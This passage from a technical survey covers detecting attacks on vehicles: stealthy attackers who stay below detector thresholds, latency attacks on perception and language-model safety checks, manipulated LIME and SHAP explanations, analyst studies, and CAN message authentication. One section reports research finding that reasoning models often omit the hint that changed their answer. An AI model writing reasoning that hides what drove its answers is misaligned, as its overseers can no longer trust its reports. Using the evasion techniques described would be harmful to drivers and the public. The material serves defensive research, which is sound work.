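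The delays are averages, so some alarms come later, and the formula assumes that successive readings are independent. It also assumes that the designer knows how an attack changes the readings. If an attack shifts them by only 0.4 standard deviations but the detector uses the scores for a shift of one standard deviation, the average score is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the total tends to fall back to zero. With the threshold of 13.8, the alarm then takes about 8 seconds on average, compared with about 1.7 seconds for a detector designed for the smaller shift. An attacker who knows the detector's settings can choose such a shift.

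### Attackers who stay under the threshold

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, studied an attacker who controls a sensor, knows exactly how the detector works and never triggers it. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by definition, so they measured how much damage the attacker can do per unit of time and plotted it against the average time between false alarms.

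Their detectors predict each sensor reading and look at the size of the error |*r<sub>k</sub>*|. The simpler kind raises an alarm when a single error exceeds a threshold τ. The other kind is a version of CUSUM that needs no model of the attack:

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\ S_k + |r_k| - \delta)$$

The detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds τ. The allowance δ is slightly larger than the usual error, so *S* stays near zero in normal operation.

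Suppose a sensor in the example car reports the distance to the van 100 times a second, and the detector predicts each report from the previous one. If the simple test tolerates errors of up to 10 centimetres, the attacker can increase the error by 10 centimetres with every report. After two seconds the van appears 20 metres further away than it is, without an alarm. If the detector instead uses CUSUM with an allowance of 1 centimetre and a threshold of 30 centimetres, the attacker can add an extra 30 centimetres once, but otherwise only 1 centimetre per report. The error after two seconds is then 2.3 metres, still without an alarm.

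Urbina and colleagues found the same pattern in a room-sized water treatment plant. The attacker made the reported water level in a tank rise more slowly than the real one, so the controller closed the inlet too late. The tank overflows when the real level is 0.3 metres above the reported one. They ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each. With the simple test, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. With CUSUM, a threshold that gave a false alarm about every 170 minutes prevented the spill. They estimated that interval from eight hours of normal operation, so it is based on only about three false alarms.

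Better predictions also slow the attacker down. In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the filters. Doing this without raising an alarm took more than five minutes against a detector with the best model, but less than three against one with a simpler linear model. Given enough time, the attacker succeeded against both. An operator who checks the tank every few minutes might still prevent the damage, but checks that infrequent would be too slow for a car travelling at 30 metres per second.

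CUSUM suits attacks that continue once they begin, but an attacker can also stop and start. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes attackers who pause before the total reaches the threshold and resume after it has fallen. Strict limits on false alarms help these attackers, because a higher threshold leaves more room for each burst. The thousandfold reduction in false alarms gives a steady, obvious attack only four more metres before detection, but it gives a patient attacker half as much room again.

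*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) bases the choice of a detector's threshold on expected damage. In a car, that would favour a low threshold near a junction, where a small error in distance can cause a crash, and a higher one on an empty road.

### Attacks that slow perception

The budget allows 41 milliseconds for perception, but an attacker can make it take longer. A latency attack makes a model or the software around it do more work than usual, so a correct answer may come too late to use.

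Camera perception usually has two stages. A detector draws boxes around objects in each frame, and a tracker matches the boxes to the objects it is already tracking. The detector's main computation takes about the same time for every frame. The tracker's work grows with the number of tracked objects times the number of new boxes. The tracker also keeps a lost object on its list for a while, in case it is only hidden.

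*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits the tracker's memory of objects that have disappeared. The altered video frames contain phantom objects that disappear and then return just before the tracker would forget them, so the list of objects keeps growing. Limiting the number of boxes per frame, as many detectors do, doesn't stop the attack. With at most 500 boxes per frame and a memory of 30 frames, the list could in theory reach 15,000 objects, and matching them with 500 boxes would take 7.5 million comparisons, while a scene with 20 objects and 20 boxes takes 400.

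Ma and colleagues tested four combinations of detector and tracker on recorded video, using three graphics processors. On the combination they considered most practical, perception took 1,082 milliseconds under attack, about 50 times as long as normal. *Overload* (2023), an earlier attack that targets only the detector, raised perception time to 411 milliseconds on the same set-up. In the budget above, 1,082 milliseconds of perception would leave the car 0.04 seconds to gather evidence.

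To find out what such delays do to a car, the team inserted them into Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. They used two scenarios, one with another car changing lanes and one at a junction with a stop sign, and ran each ten times per combination. The car crashed in 95 percent of runs on average. It crashed in about 30 percent with the two earlier attacks and never without an attack. (The paper's introduction gives 70 percent, but its results table averages 95.)

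The simulation applied only the delay, and the simulated car never processed the altered frames. The attacker also needed full knowledge of the detector and direct control of the pixels, and Ma and colleagues say it is unclear whether the attack would work in the physical world. *SlowPerception* (2024) later used a projector to create the phantom objects. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that *SlowPerception* had an average delay of 2.5 seconds, with collisions in 97 percent of simulated runs.

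Other tests found much smaller effects. On the Jetson AGX Orin, SlowTrack raised the 99th-percentile perception time from 41.4 to 190.9 milliseconds, which adds 4.5 metres of travel at motorway speed rather than 31. The survey also describes EVADE, an independent test of four attacks on the step that removes duplicate boxes. Those attacks failed when the car used a different version or size of the detector. EVADE's calculations suggest they can't cause even a 100-millisecond delay when a graphics processor does this step. But EVADE didn't cover attacks on the tracker, where the work now tends to accumulate.

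Newer detectors don't need the duplicate-removal step, which seems to rule out the older attacks. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked three such detectors in *TrackFlood*. The detectors' running time stayed within 1 percent of normal, but the extra boxes produced by the attack slowed the tracker. When the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, perception with a common tracker took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long and never missed its 33-millisecond deadline. With 32 steps, a much more visible change, one tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

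### Keeping perception on time

A defender can limit the work if the limit comes before the slow step. TrackShield caps the number of known objects and boxes that enter each round of matching. Capping the number of boxes a detector outputs doesn't reduce the work it has already done, and the tracker's list can still grow from frame to frame. TrackShield also monitors the size and growth of that list. If one frame looks abnormal, it admits fewer new objects, and if the abnormality persists, it deletes objects with weak evidence.

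On the Jetson, this reduced the tracker's time under attack from 139.9 to 6.3 milliseconds, and the 99th-percentile time for all of perception from 190.9 to 48.8 milliseconds. The cap alone reduced the tracker's time to 12.6 milliseconds. TrackShield counts objects instead of measuring time because a hot processor or another busy program would also cause delays and set off false alarms.

However, a tracker that finishes on time can still be wrong. SlowTrack reduced a standard tracking accuracy score from 57 to 1, and Gu and colleagues don't try to recover the lost accuracy. A car with TrackShield would get its list of objects on time, but the list might be mostly phantom objects. Gu and colleagues also tested only attacks designed for an undefended tracker. With a different tracker that compares the appearance of each box, the appearance step alone took almost 11 seconds because it ran before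 the cap applied.

Training can also help. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) trained a detector on such attacks, which raised its speed under attack on a smaller Jetson from 13 to 43 frames a second and cut the time per frame from 77 to 23 milliseconds.

The same attacks could delay an intrusion detector that shares a processor with perception. A carmaker could avoid this by giving the detector its own small processor, but the detector would then have fewer computing resources.

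### On board or remote

A larger model on a remote server might get more evidence from each reading. Suppose a small model in the car extracts 0.1 nats per reading and takes 1.4 seconds to raise an alarm. A remote model that extracts 0.5 nats per reading would take 0.28 seconds plus the time for data to travel both ways. With a 0.1-second round trip, it would raise the alarm about one second sooner. If the small model also extracts 0.5 nats per reading, the remote one only adds delay.

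That comparison assumes a working connection, and Hamad and Steinhorst's first objection to relying on remote security centres is that the car may not have one. Their second objection is the volume of data, and how serious that is depends on what the car sends. A mobile connection can carry the CAN bus traffic, but one uncompressed high-definition camera at 30 frames a second produces about 1.5 billion bits per second.

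Their third objection is that the people and procedures involved can take days or weeks to deal with a security incident, even when the affected component is critical. They therefore want each vehicle to detect and respond to incidents by itself, and to share information with the centre for use across the fleet. They also distinguish automated responses, which engineers program in advance for each kind of alarm, from autonomous ones, which the vehicle works out for itself. Automated responses are easier to test before the car goes on the road, but they can only cover situations that somebody anticipated.

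As a compromise, a small model can answer when it is confident and send only the difficult cases to a server, but attackers can exploit the confidence test. The survey describes DeepSloth, an attack on a model split between a small device and the cloud. Altered images made the device send at least 96 percent of its inputs to the cloud, and on one set of images the average response time rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. That delay is harmless by itself, but requests can queue up at a server shared by many cars.

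GateDrain, another attack in the survey, fills such a queue without sending any extra requests. It makes easy cases look difficult, so devices forward cases they would normally handle themselves. Capping the total number of forwarded cases cut the response time for the slowest 1 percent of ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. At 30 metres per second, a car would travel under 3 metres during that wait instead of 51. But the cap also made the server reject 52 percent of legitimate requests from devices that hadn't proved their identity, up from 3 percent. When the server rejects a car's request, the car has to rely on its small model in the cases where that model was least confident.

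### Checks on robots that use language

Liu and colleagues' survey of robots built on large pretrained models lists strict time limits among the main differences between securing a robot and securing a chatbot. A rule written in ordinary code, such as a speed limit, takes almost no time to check. A language model used to check whether an action is safe has to process the scene and then generate its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At 50 tokens a second, a 25-token answer takes half a second to generate. A household robot moving at one metre per second travels half a metre in that time, and the example car travels 15 metres.

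The designer can ask the model for a one-word verdict, but the model may then have less chance to reason about an unfamiliar scene. An attacker can also try to make the model write more. The survey by Gu and colleagues mentions a single innocent-looking prompt that caused a model to produce tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. At 50 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens take more than three minutes. Because a model may not follow an instruction to be brief, only a limit that the software enforces can guarantee a short output. The robot then needs a rule for handling an unfinished verdict.

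A detector could instead watch the model's internal numbers while it writes, and the delay formula then applies again. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect when a language model starts inventing things. The signal is 33 numbers per token, and the estimated divergence is about 3.5 nats, seven times the strongest case in the car example. For one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

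At 50 tokens a second, one false alarm every 100 tokens would mean one every two seconds. Allowing only one per million tokens, or about one every five and a half hours, raises the minimum delay to about four tokens, which is still less than a tenth of a second. The formula is less exact for delays this short, and the 3.5 nats comes from a simplified statistical model. The estimate is also based on invented text rather than an attack, and someone trying to hijack a robot could aim for a smaller change. Even so, the estimate suggests that monitoring the model as it writes could be much faster than having a second model check the output afterwards.

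### The cost of braking for nothing

A detector that acts quickly will sometimes act on a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm makes the example car brake at 8 metres per second squared, with another car 30 metres behind at the same speed. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the cars collide after 3.25 seconds, with the second car going 12 metres per second (43 km/h) faster than the first. An emergency stop after a false alarm can therefore be as dangerous as a ghost object.

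A fleet of a million cars that each drive for an hour a day would make 360,000 needless emergency stops daily at one false alarm per million readings, and 360 at one per billion. Both figures are optimistic, because normal disturbances such as potholes come in bursts.

The car can partly avoid this problem by responding in stages. With 0.5 nats per reading, a low threshold that gives a false alarm every 17 minutes would trigger after about 0.23 seconds, and the car would only ease off the accelerator. A higher threshold that gives one false alarm per 116 days of driving would trigger after 0.41 seconds, and the car would then brake hard. The car would travel about five metres between the two. TrackShield responds in a similar way, and its tests show the harm in acting too soon. Its accuracy score on ordinary video fell by about one point with a cautious setting, but from 57 to 15 with the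 most aggressive one, because the software kept deleting real objects.

An attacker may also want the car to stop. If every alarm leads to emergency braking, they can set off the detector with a few crude forged messages, which is much easier than forging a brake request that the car will obey. Hamad and Steinhorst recommend that the vehicle judge how serious an attack is by what the car is doing at the time, since false GPS data matters much less in a car park than on a motorway. The same alarm could then keep a parked car from starting, but make a moving car increase its distance from the car in front and look for a safe place to stop.

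## What people can learn from a detector's output

Even when an alarm arrives in time, someone may have to decide how to respond. Suppose the example car's detector reports "abnormality 0.9 on the brake identifier". An engineer, an analyst and a driver might read that message, and each needs different information from it.

An engineer wants to know whether the detector is responding to the attack itself. A detector trained on the Car-Hacking recordings might instead react to the car standing still, and would then need repair. The engineer has days to find out and can look inside the model. An analyst in a security centre handles alarms from thousands of cars and may have a few minutes for each. The analyst needs to know whether the alarm means an attack and whether other cars show the same signs. A driver or remote operator has seconds, and mostly needs an instruction that is nearly always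 right.

Researchers often ignore the differences between the people who read a detector's explanations. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) went through more than 300 papers and analysed 75 of them. They found 17 that never specified whom the explanations were for, and six that treated a model's designer and its user as the same person. They also count attackers among the readers, because an explanation of what a detector looks for helps somebody trying to evade it.

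### Splitting a score between its causes

An explanation method states which parts of an input most influenced a model's output. Take a detector with only two inputs, whether a brake request arrived at an odd time and whether it contradicts the radar. Suppose it gives these scores:

| Timing | Radar | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Agrees | 0.1 |
| Odd | Agrees | 0.3 |
| Normal | Contradicts | 0.4 |
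| Odd | Contradicts | 0.9 |

The alarm's score of 0.9 is 0.8 above the normal score of 0.1. SHAP, a widely used method, divides that 0.8 between the two inputs, the timing and the radar contradiction, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. It switches the inputs from normal to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes in score. Switching the timing first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, a change of 0.2. Switching it second raises the score from 0.4 to 0.9, a change of 0.5. The timing's share is the average, 0.35. The radar contradiction's share, calculated the same way, is 0.45, and the two shares add up to 0.8.

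LIME, an older method, makes altered copies of the input, runs the detector on each, and fits a simple model *g* to the results. It chooses the *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{i} \pi_i \,\big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2$$

where *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the detector's score for copy *i* and π*<sub>i</sub>* is larger for copies closer to the original. Suppose the original has weight 1, the copies with one change have weight 1/2, and the copy with two changes has weight 1/4. The best fit is then

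$$g = -0.03 + 0.4\,T + 0.5\,R$$

where *T* is 1 for odd timing and *R* is 1 for a contradiction. The explanation consists of the two weights, 0.4 and 0.5. The simple model gives the alarm a score of 0.87 instead of 0.9, because adding separate effects can't express that the two signs together count for more than their sum. If all four copies had the same weight, the fit would return SHAP's 0.35 and 0.45. The numbers therefore depend partly on a choice that has nothing to do with the detector.

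A one-second window of 1,600 messages with eight content bytes each has 12,800 inputs, too many for any computer to test every combination. SHAP and LIME instead test a random sample of combinations, so two runs on the same alarm can give different explanations.

Other methods avoid sampling by using the network's internals. The simplest ranks the inputs by the gradient of the score. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral input, such as all zeros, to the actual input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backwards through the network, keeping the total constant at each layer.

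### Testing the explanations

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compares six explanation methods on four systems. Two detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files, and one finds vulnerable code. To measure faithfulness, the team removed the features that an explanation ranked highest and recorded how far the detector's score fell. A steep fall suggests that the explanation identified the features the detector uses. To measure stability, they ran each method three times on the same inputs and compared the top features. The table gives averages over the four systems. LEMNA is a variant of LIME designed for security.

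| Method | Uses the network's internals | Score remaining as top features are removed (lower is better) | Overlap between runs | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | No | 0.58 | 35% | 0.21 s |
| SHAP | No | 0.82 | 28% | 4.8 s |
| LEMNA | No | 0.70 | 29% | 180 s |
| Gradients | Yes | 0.60 | 100% | 0.005 s |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.43 | 100% | 0.30 s |
| LRP | Yes | 0.45 | 100% | 0.05 s |

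Integrated gradients and LRP were the best explanation methods overall. LIME and SHAP, which rely on sampling, were especially unstable on one of the Android systems, where an input can have hundreds of thousands of features. Between runs on that system, LIME's top features overlapped by 4 percent and SHAP's by less than 1 percent. An analyst who ran either method twice on the same alarm would get two almost entirely different lists of features.

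Sampling methods can also fail to produce any explanation. They need some altered copies that change the detector's verdict, and random changes rarely make a harmless app look malicious. In one Android collection, only 31 percent of the harmless apps had enough such copies. Sampling methods would probably have the same problem explaining why a car's detector had let a message pass, which is important to know after a missed attack.

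The times come from an ordinary server processor of that period, and newer hardware would shorten them. At these times, the example car would travel 144 metres at motorway speed while SHAP computed an explanation, and 1.5 metres while LRP did. For methods that use the network's internals, the time somebody needs to read an explanation is more of an obstacle than the time needed to compute it.

One weakness of the faithfulness test is that setting features to zero can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, which may itself lower the score. A faithful explanation may also accurately describe a bad detector, which makes it useful to engineers. Warnecke and colleagues found that all four systems were strongly influenced by features unrelated to security. In the PDF detector, one of these was the number of page boxes in US letter size. That detector also relied heavily on JavaScript,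 which appeared in 88 percent of the malicious files and 6 percent of the harmless ones, so an attacker might avoid detection by hiding it.

The best-supported use of explanations in security is finding shortcuts this way, as Engelen and colleagues did in the office network data. An engineer can test a suspected shortcut by removing the feature and retraining, so a wrong explanation wastes some time but does little other harm.

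Explanations of a vehicle detector's output are also easier to understand when the features have meaningful names. Carmakers keep their message formats secret, so an outside researcher's explanation might refer only to "byte 3 of this identifier", which the carmaker can translate into "requested braking". Detectors such as CANShield and CANet give a simple explanation without any extra method, because the quantity they reconstruct worst is probably the forged one. But a forged speed can also make genuine readings look wrong, so the largest error may belong to a genuine reading.

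### Explanations that hide the reason

The supplier of a model can manipulate its explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that the altered copies look different from real data. They trained a second model to recognise such copies and built a combined classifier:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

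*f* is the model the supplier wants to use and ψ is a harmless one. Real cases go to *f*, but LIME and SHAP mostly send altered copies, which go to ψ, so their explanations describe ψ. The team tested this on data about criminal defendants, crime in US communities and loan applicants. Their *f* decided purely by race or gender, and they report that neither method marked that attribute as important for any test case.

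A supplier could do the same with a car's detector. Suppose *f* ignores any forged brake request that contains a certain byte value. Copies that mix normal and abnormal bytes would look artificial and go to ψ, so the byte would never appear in the explanations. The attack requires control of the model, so it matters most when a carmaker buys a detector it can't inspect. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. Methods that use the network's internals don't rely on altered copies, but Warnecke and colleagues cite other attacks that can make these methods produce almost any explanation. They rate all six methods as weak against manipulation, but note that the attacks need access to parts of the system and are harder to carry out on program code than on images.

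### Reasoning written by the model

A driving model such as Alpamayo outputs explanations of its actions in plain language, which a person can read much faster than a list of weights. But a plausible explanation may not describe what caused the action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are now old, and the experiment did not involve driving, but it shows that reasoning can read well and still omit the deciding factor.

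Engineers can apply the same test to a car. If the text gives the van as the reason for braking, they can remove the van from the recorded images and run the model again. If it still brakes just as hard, the van wasn't the reason. The test takes a second run and a good way to erase the van, so it suits testing before release better than checking on the road.

Reasoning text can be useful even when it is incomplete, as in the robot test where GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision before obeying the sign. But a monitor shouldn't treat an action as safe just because the text mentions no danger.

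### What analysts make of alarms

Most evidence about people comes from security centres that watch company networks, the nearest equivalent to one that watches a fleet of cars.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed. The 99 percent in the title is one analyst's estimate. The interviews suggest that most of these alarms are "benign triggers", in which the tool works as designed but the activity is legitimate. For example, one company sells a piece of furniture whose name resembles a database command, and every sale sets off an alarm for a database attack.

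Harmless activity would sometimes trigger a detector in a car too. A mechanic's diagnostic tool sends extra messages on the CAN bus, much as an attacker might. An explanation of the alert based on the messages' odd timing would be accurate, but it would not help the analyst, who needs to know that the car is in a garage.

Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they lose respect for tools that don't explain their alarms. One complained about products where "you don't tell me the reason you fire". The analysts had more confidence in alarms that combined several sources, particularly when their own team had written the rules.

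Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, asked 18 practitioners about machine-learning tools and showed them four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar past examples, and the history of the suspicious object. Participants found existing methods helpful for checking a model, but they also wanted context to help them understand the event and decide what to do next, which these methods mostly don't provide. Some worried that explanations would overload or mislead analysts. Rules weren't always easier to understand than learned models, especially when somebody else had written them.

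These studies record opinions, and analysts may be wrong about what helps them. Nadeem and colleagues found that only 14 percent of the work they reviewed tested explanations on users, with a median of eight participants.

### Right answers without the right reasons

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European security operations centre six real cases from its records. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes in total to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and write down why.

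The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right, or 83 percent, but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. In one case, involving ordinary traffic from software developers, 11 analysts chose correctly and only one could explain why. The 83 percent is also less impressive given that the study labelled four of the six cases as false alarms, so always answering "false alarm" would have scored 67 percent.

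Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the database of the company's machines. Moosmann and colleagues suspect that participants struggled to find and organise it under time pressure. The study is small and covers one centre, but it suggests that explaining the detector's score may not address this difficulty.

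Some newer tools focus on the evidence instead. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working centre that collects evidence from several systems and drafts a report, but leaves the decision to the analyst. *ContextBuddy* (2025) presents evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending one. For the brake alarm, such a tool could show the radar distance, the car's location, its recent repairs, and whether other cars had reported the same message.

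### When the software is wrong

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent that judges whether emails reported by employees are malicious. Microsoft, which employs Bono, sells the agent to security centres. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails. One group worked without the agent. Another saw the agent's verdict and a short reason for each email, and knew roughly how often it was right. The third received the emails in the order the agent had put them, but didn't know an agent was involved.

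The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono added some. He relabelled malicious emails as harmless and attached a plausible explanation written for a harmless email. He also relabelled harmless emails as malicious. Each analyst received one error of each kind. The table compares the first two groups, using error rates calculated from his results.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, without the agent | Analysts wrong, with verdict and reason |
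|---|---|---|
| Correctly "malicious" | 18% | 12% |
| Correctly "harmless" | 35% | 14% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | 48% | 54% |
| Wrongly "harmless" | 17% | 46% |

The agent reduced mistakes overall. At these rates, an analyst would misjudge about eight of the 25 emails working alone and about four with the agent. But analysts who saw the agent's false reassurance missed the malicious email almost three times as often. Their trust was reasonable, since Bono had told them that 95 percent of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right. The difference for planted accusations could easily be due to chance.

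Bono concludes that analysts don't need to review emails the agent classifies as harmless, because they mostly agree with its verdicts. With the original emails, analysts who reviewed only what the agent flagged found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts working without the agent. He attributes 83 percent of the gain to the shorter queue and 17 percent to the agent's verdicts and reasons.

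Whether analysts should review only the emails an agent flags depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. If the agent flags 80 percent of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88 percent of those, together they stop about 70 percent. If analysts also reviewed the emails labeled harmless and caught 54 percent of the attacks the agent missed, the total would rise to about 81 percent. The lower figure might be acceptable to a company filtering phishing emails but not to a carmaker trying to block forged brake requests.

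Analysts in the trial saw the verdict and the reason together, so the trial can't separate their effects. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation. The 12 analysts and 12 graduate students in the study each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Mental workload (0–100) |
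|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices tended to accept them uncritically. Explanations of what would change the verdict took longer and made people think harder. Rajhans didn't include alerts with no explanation, so the study can't show whether any style works better than a verdict alone. It also measured trust with a questionnaire, and a higher score doesn't mean people trusted the software only when it was right. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), few experiments have tested how such signals affect analysts' decisions.

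### A driver has less time than an analyst

Even the fastest style took nearly 17 seconds per alert, during which the example car would travel 500 metres. Drivers taking over from automation have a harder task because they must also look up, understand the road and regain control.

In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph, roughly the speed of the example car. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Nothing urgent was happening, so the longest times overstate the delay in an emergency. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues tested more urgent situations, warning drivers five or seven seconds before the car reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided faster than those given seven, but generally drove worse.

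The car in the earlier calculation had 1.08 seconds to spare before it had to brake for the van. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 57 metres during even the fastest takeover in the simulator. A seven-second warning would have to come 210 metres before the van, but the car first detects the van at 100 metres. So the car has to make the first response itself.

Bo Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found that drivers take over from automated driving faster when the situation is urgent and when they aren't holding a device. They also respond faster to warnings by sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. An explanation on a screen is therefore a poor way to prompt a takeover, though it could help afterwards.

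Attention also fades when people have little to do. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Such lapses can be fatal on the road. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, while the safety operator was looking at a phone. The operator looked up about a second before the crash. Nobody had attacked the car, and its software wasn't designed to warn the operator.

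The connection to a remote operator adds to the delay, and the operator may see the same false picture as the car if an attacker has altered the camera's data. But a person can recognise a planted sign as a trick when the model can't, so a remote operator could help a car that has already slowed down or stopped.

Slow attacks leave more time. If an attacker gradually shifts the car's estimated position, the detector may need many seconds to gather evidence, and the car may be able to continue safely for a while. A message such as "position unreliable, prepare to drive" then gives the driver an instruction and enough reason to stop relying on the map.

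### Trust and tested reliability

*AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) takes the common view that people need transparency and explanations to work well with autonomous systems. It proposes a framework for military teams and reports no measurements. The experience of the analysts who lost respect for unexplained alarms supports this view, since people who distrust a detector will ignore it.

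The competing view is that people trust a detector because of its results. Most practitioners in the study by Mink and colleagues considered correct classification a key factor in adopting a tool, and saw false alarms as a tool's worst weakness. This view is hard to dispute for a driver with two seconds to react. The driver can't check an explanation in that time, and will learn to ignore a detector that raises thousands of false alarms for each real one, however good its explanations are.

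But tests can only measure reliability against attacks that somebody has tried, and good scores can come from shortcuts in the data. An explanation can reveal such a shortcut if somebody has the time and independent evidence to check the explanation. Engineers usually have both, and analysts have them if their tools bring the evidence together. A plausible but unchecked explanation can make things worse, as it may have done for the analysts who believed the agent's false reassurance.

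## Defences that do not need examples of attacks

A carmaker knows much more about its own car than about the people who might attack it. It knows which computer should send the brake request, how quickly the car slows when the brakes work, and how much road it needs to stop. Defences built on this knowledge check whether the car is behaving as it should, so they can catch an attack that nobody has recorded.

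### Proving who sent the brake request

A message authentication code adds the proof of origin that CAN frames lack. The controller that sends brake requests shares a secret key with the brake unit. For each request, the controller feeds the key, the message and a counter into a cryptographic function and attaches the result. The brake unit repeats the calculation and ignores the request if the results differ. The counter goes up with every message, so the brake unit also rejects a genuine "do not brake" message that an attacker has recorded and sent again later.

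A full code is usually 16 bytes long, but a CAN frame holds only eight bytes of content. AUTOSAR, a software standard that many carmakers share, therefore includes a four-byte version with 24 bits of code and 8 bits of counter. A random guess at the 24-bit code has a one in 16.8 million chance of being right. An attacker who sent 1,000 guesses a second would need about 4.7 hours on average to succeed, and the brake unit would reject millions of messages in that time.

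Even a four-byte code takes up half of a frame's content, so if the brake request already fills its eight bytes, the code needs a separate frame. A frame needs about 47 bits besides its content, so one with eight bytes of content has 111 bits and one with four has 79. Suppose the example car's bus runs at 500,000 bits a second and carries 2,000 full frames a second. These occupy the wires 44 percent of the time. Adding a code frame for each would raise this to 76 percent, and low-priority messages would wait longer. Carmakers can avoid this by adding codes only to critical messages, or by using CAN FD, a newer version that allows 64 bytes of content. The extra frame delays the brake request by only 0.16 milliseconds, in which the car travels half a centimetre at motorway speed, and a chip with an encryption circuit typically computes the code in microseconds.

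Authentication works best against masquerade attacks, which detectors struggle with most because the forged messages arrive at the usual rate. An attacker without the key can't give those messages the right code. Serag and colleagues cite a 2020 scheme, MAuth-CAN, described in its title as "masquerade-attack-proof". A wrong code is also much clearer evidence of an attack than an abnormality score, although a garage could set off the same alarm by fitting a new control unit with the wrong key.

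The protection has gaps even on the bus. An attacker can still silence the genuine sender or flood the bus with high-priority messages. An attacker who takes over the controller also gets its key, and because sender and receiver share one key, a compromised brake unit could forge the controller's requests. Most importantly, the code shows only where a message came from. If a laser creates a false car in the LiDAR data, the planner's request for emergency braking will still carry a valid code.

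### Predicting the next reading

A car can't jump sideways or lose half its speed in an instant. In their survey of this kind of defence for vehicles, Akowuah and Kong use the term "physical invariant" for a property that always holds in a physical system. A detector can use such properties to predict the next sensor reading from the current state and the command, and then measure the difference between the prediction and the actual reading, called the residual.

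Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, illustrate the idea with two equations for steps of 0.1 seconds. For the car's speed *v*, its requested acceleration *a* and the distance *d* to the stationary van, they become

$$v_{k+1} = v_k + 0.1\,a_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_{k+1} = d_k - 0.1\,v_k$$

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the van is 50 metres ahead, and the planner has requested −5 metres per second squared. After 0.1 seconds, the predicted speed is 20 − 0.5 = 19.5 metres per second and the predicted distance is 50 − 2 = 48 metres. The sensors then report 20.0 metres per second and 48.1 metres. The distance residual of 0.1 metres is unremarkable. But if the speed reading is normally off by about 0.1 metres per second, the speed residual of 0.5 is five times the usual error. The car isn't slowing down, although the planner requested braking.

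One odd reading isn't enough for an alarm, so the detector can add up the residuals with the CUSUM test described earlier. With an allowance of 0.15 and a threshold of 1, the total rises from 0.35 to 0.70 to 1.05, which triggers the alarm after 0.3 seconds, when the car has travelled six metres. The cause might be a forged "do not brake" message, a broken brake line or ice. The detector can't distinguish between these, but the car has to react to all three.

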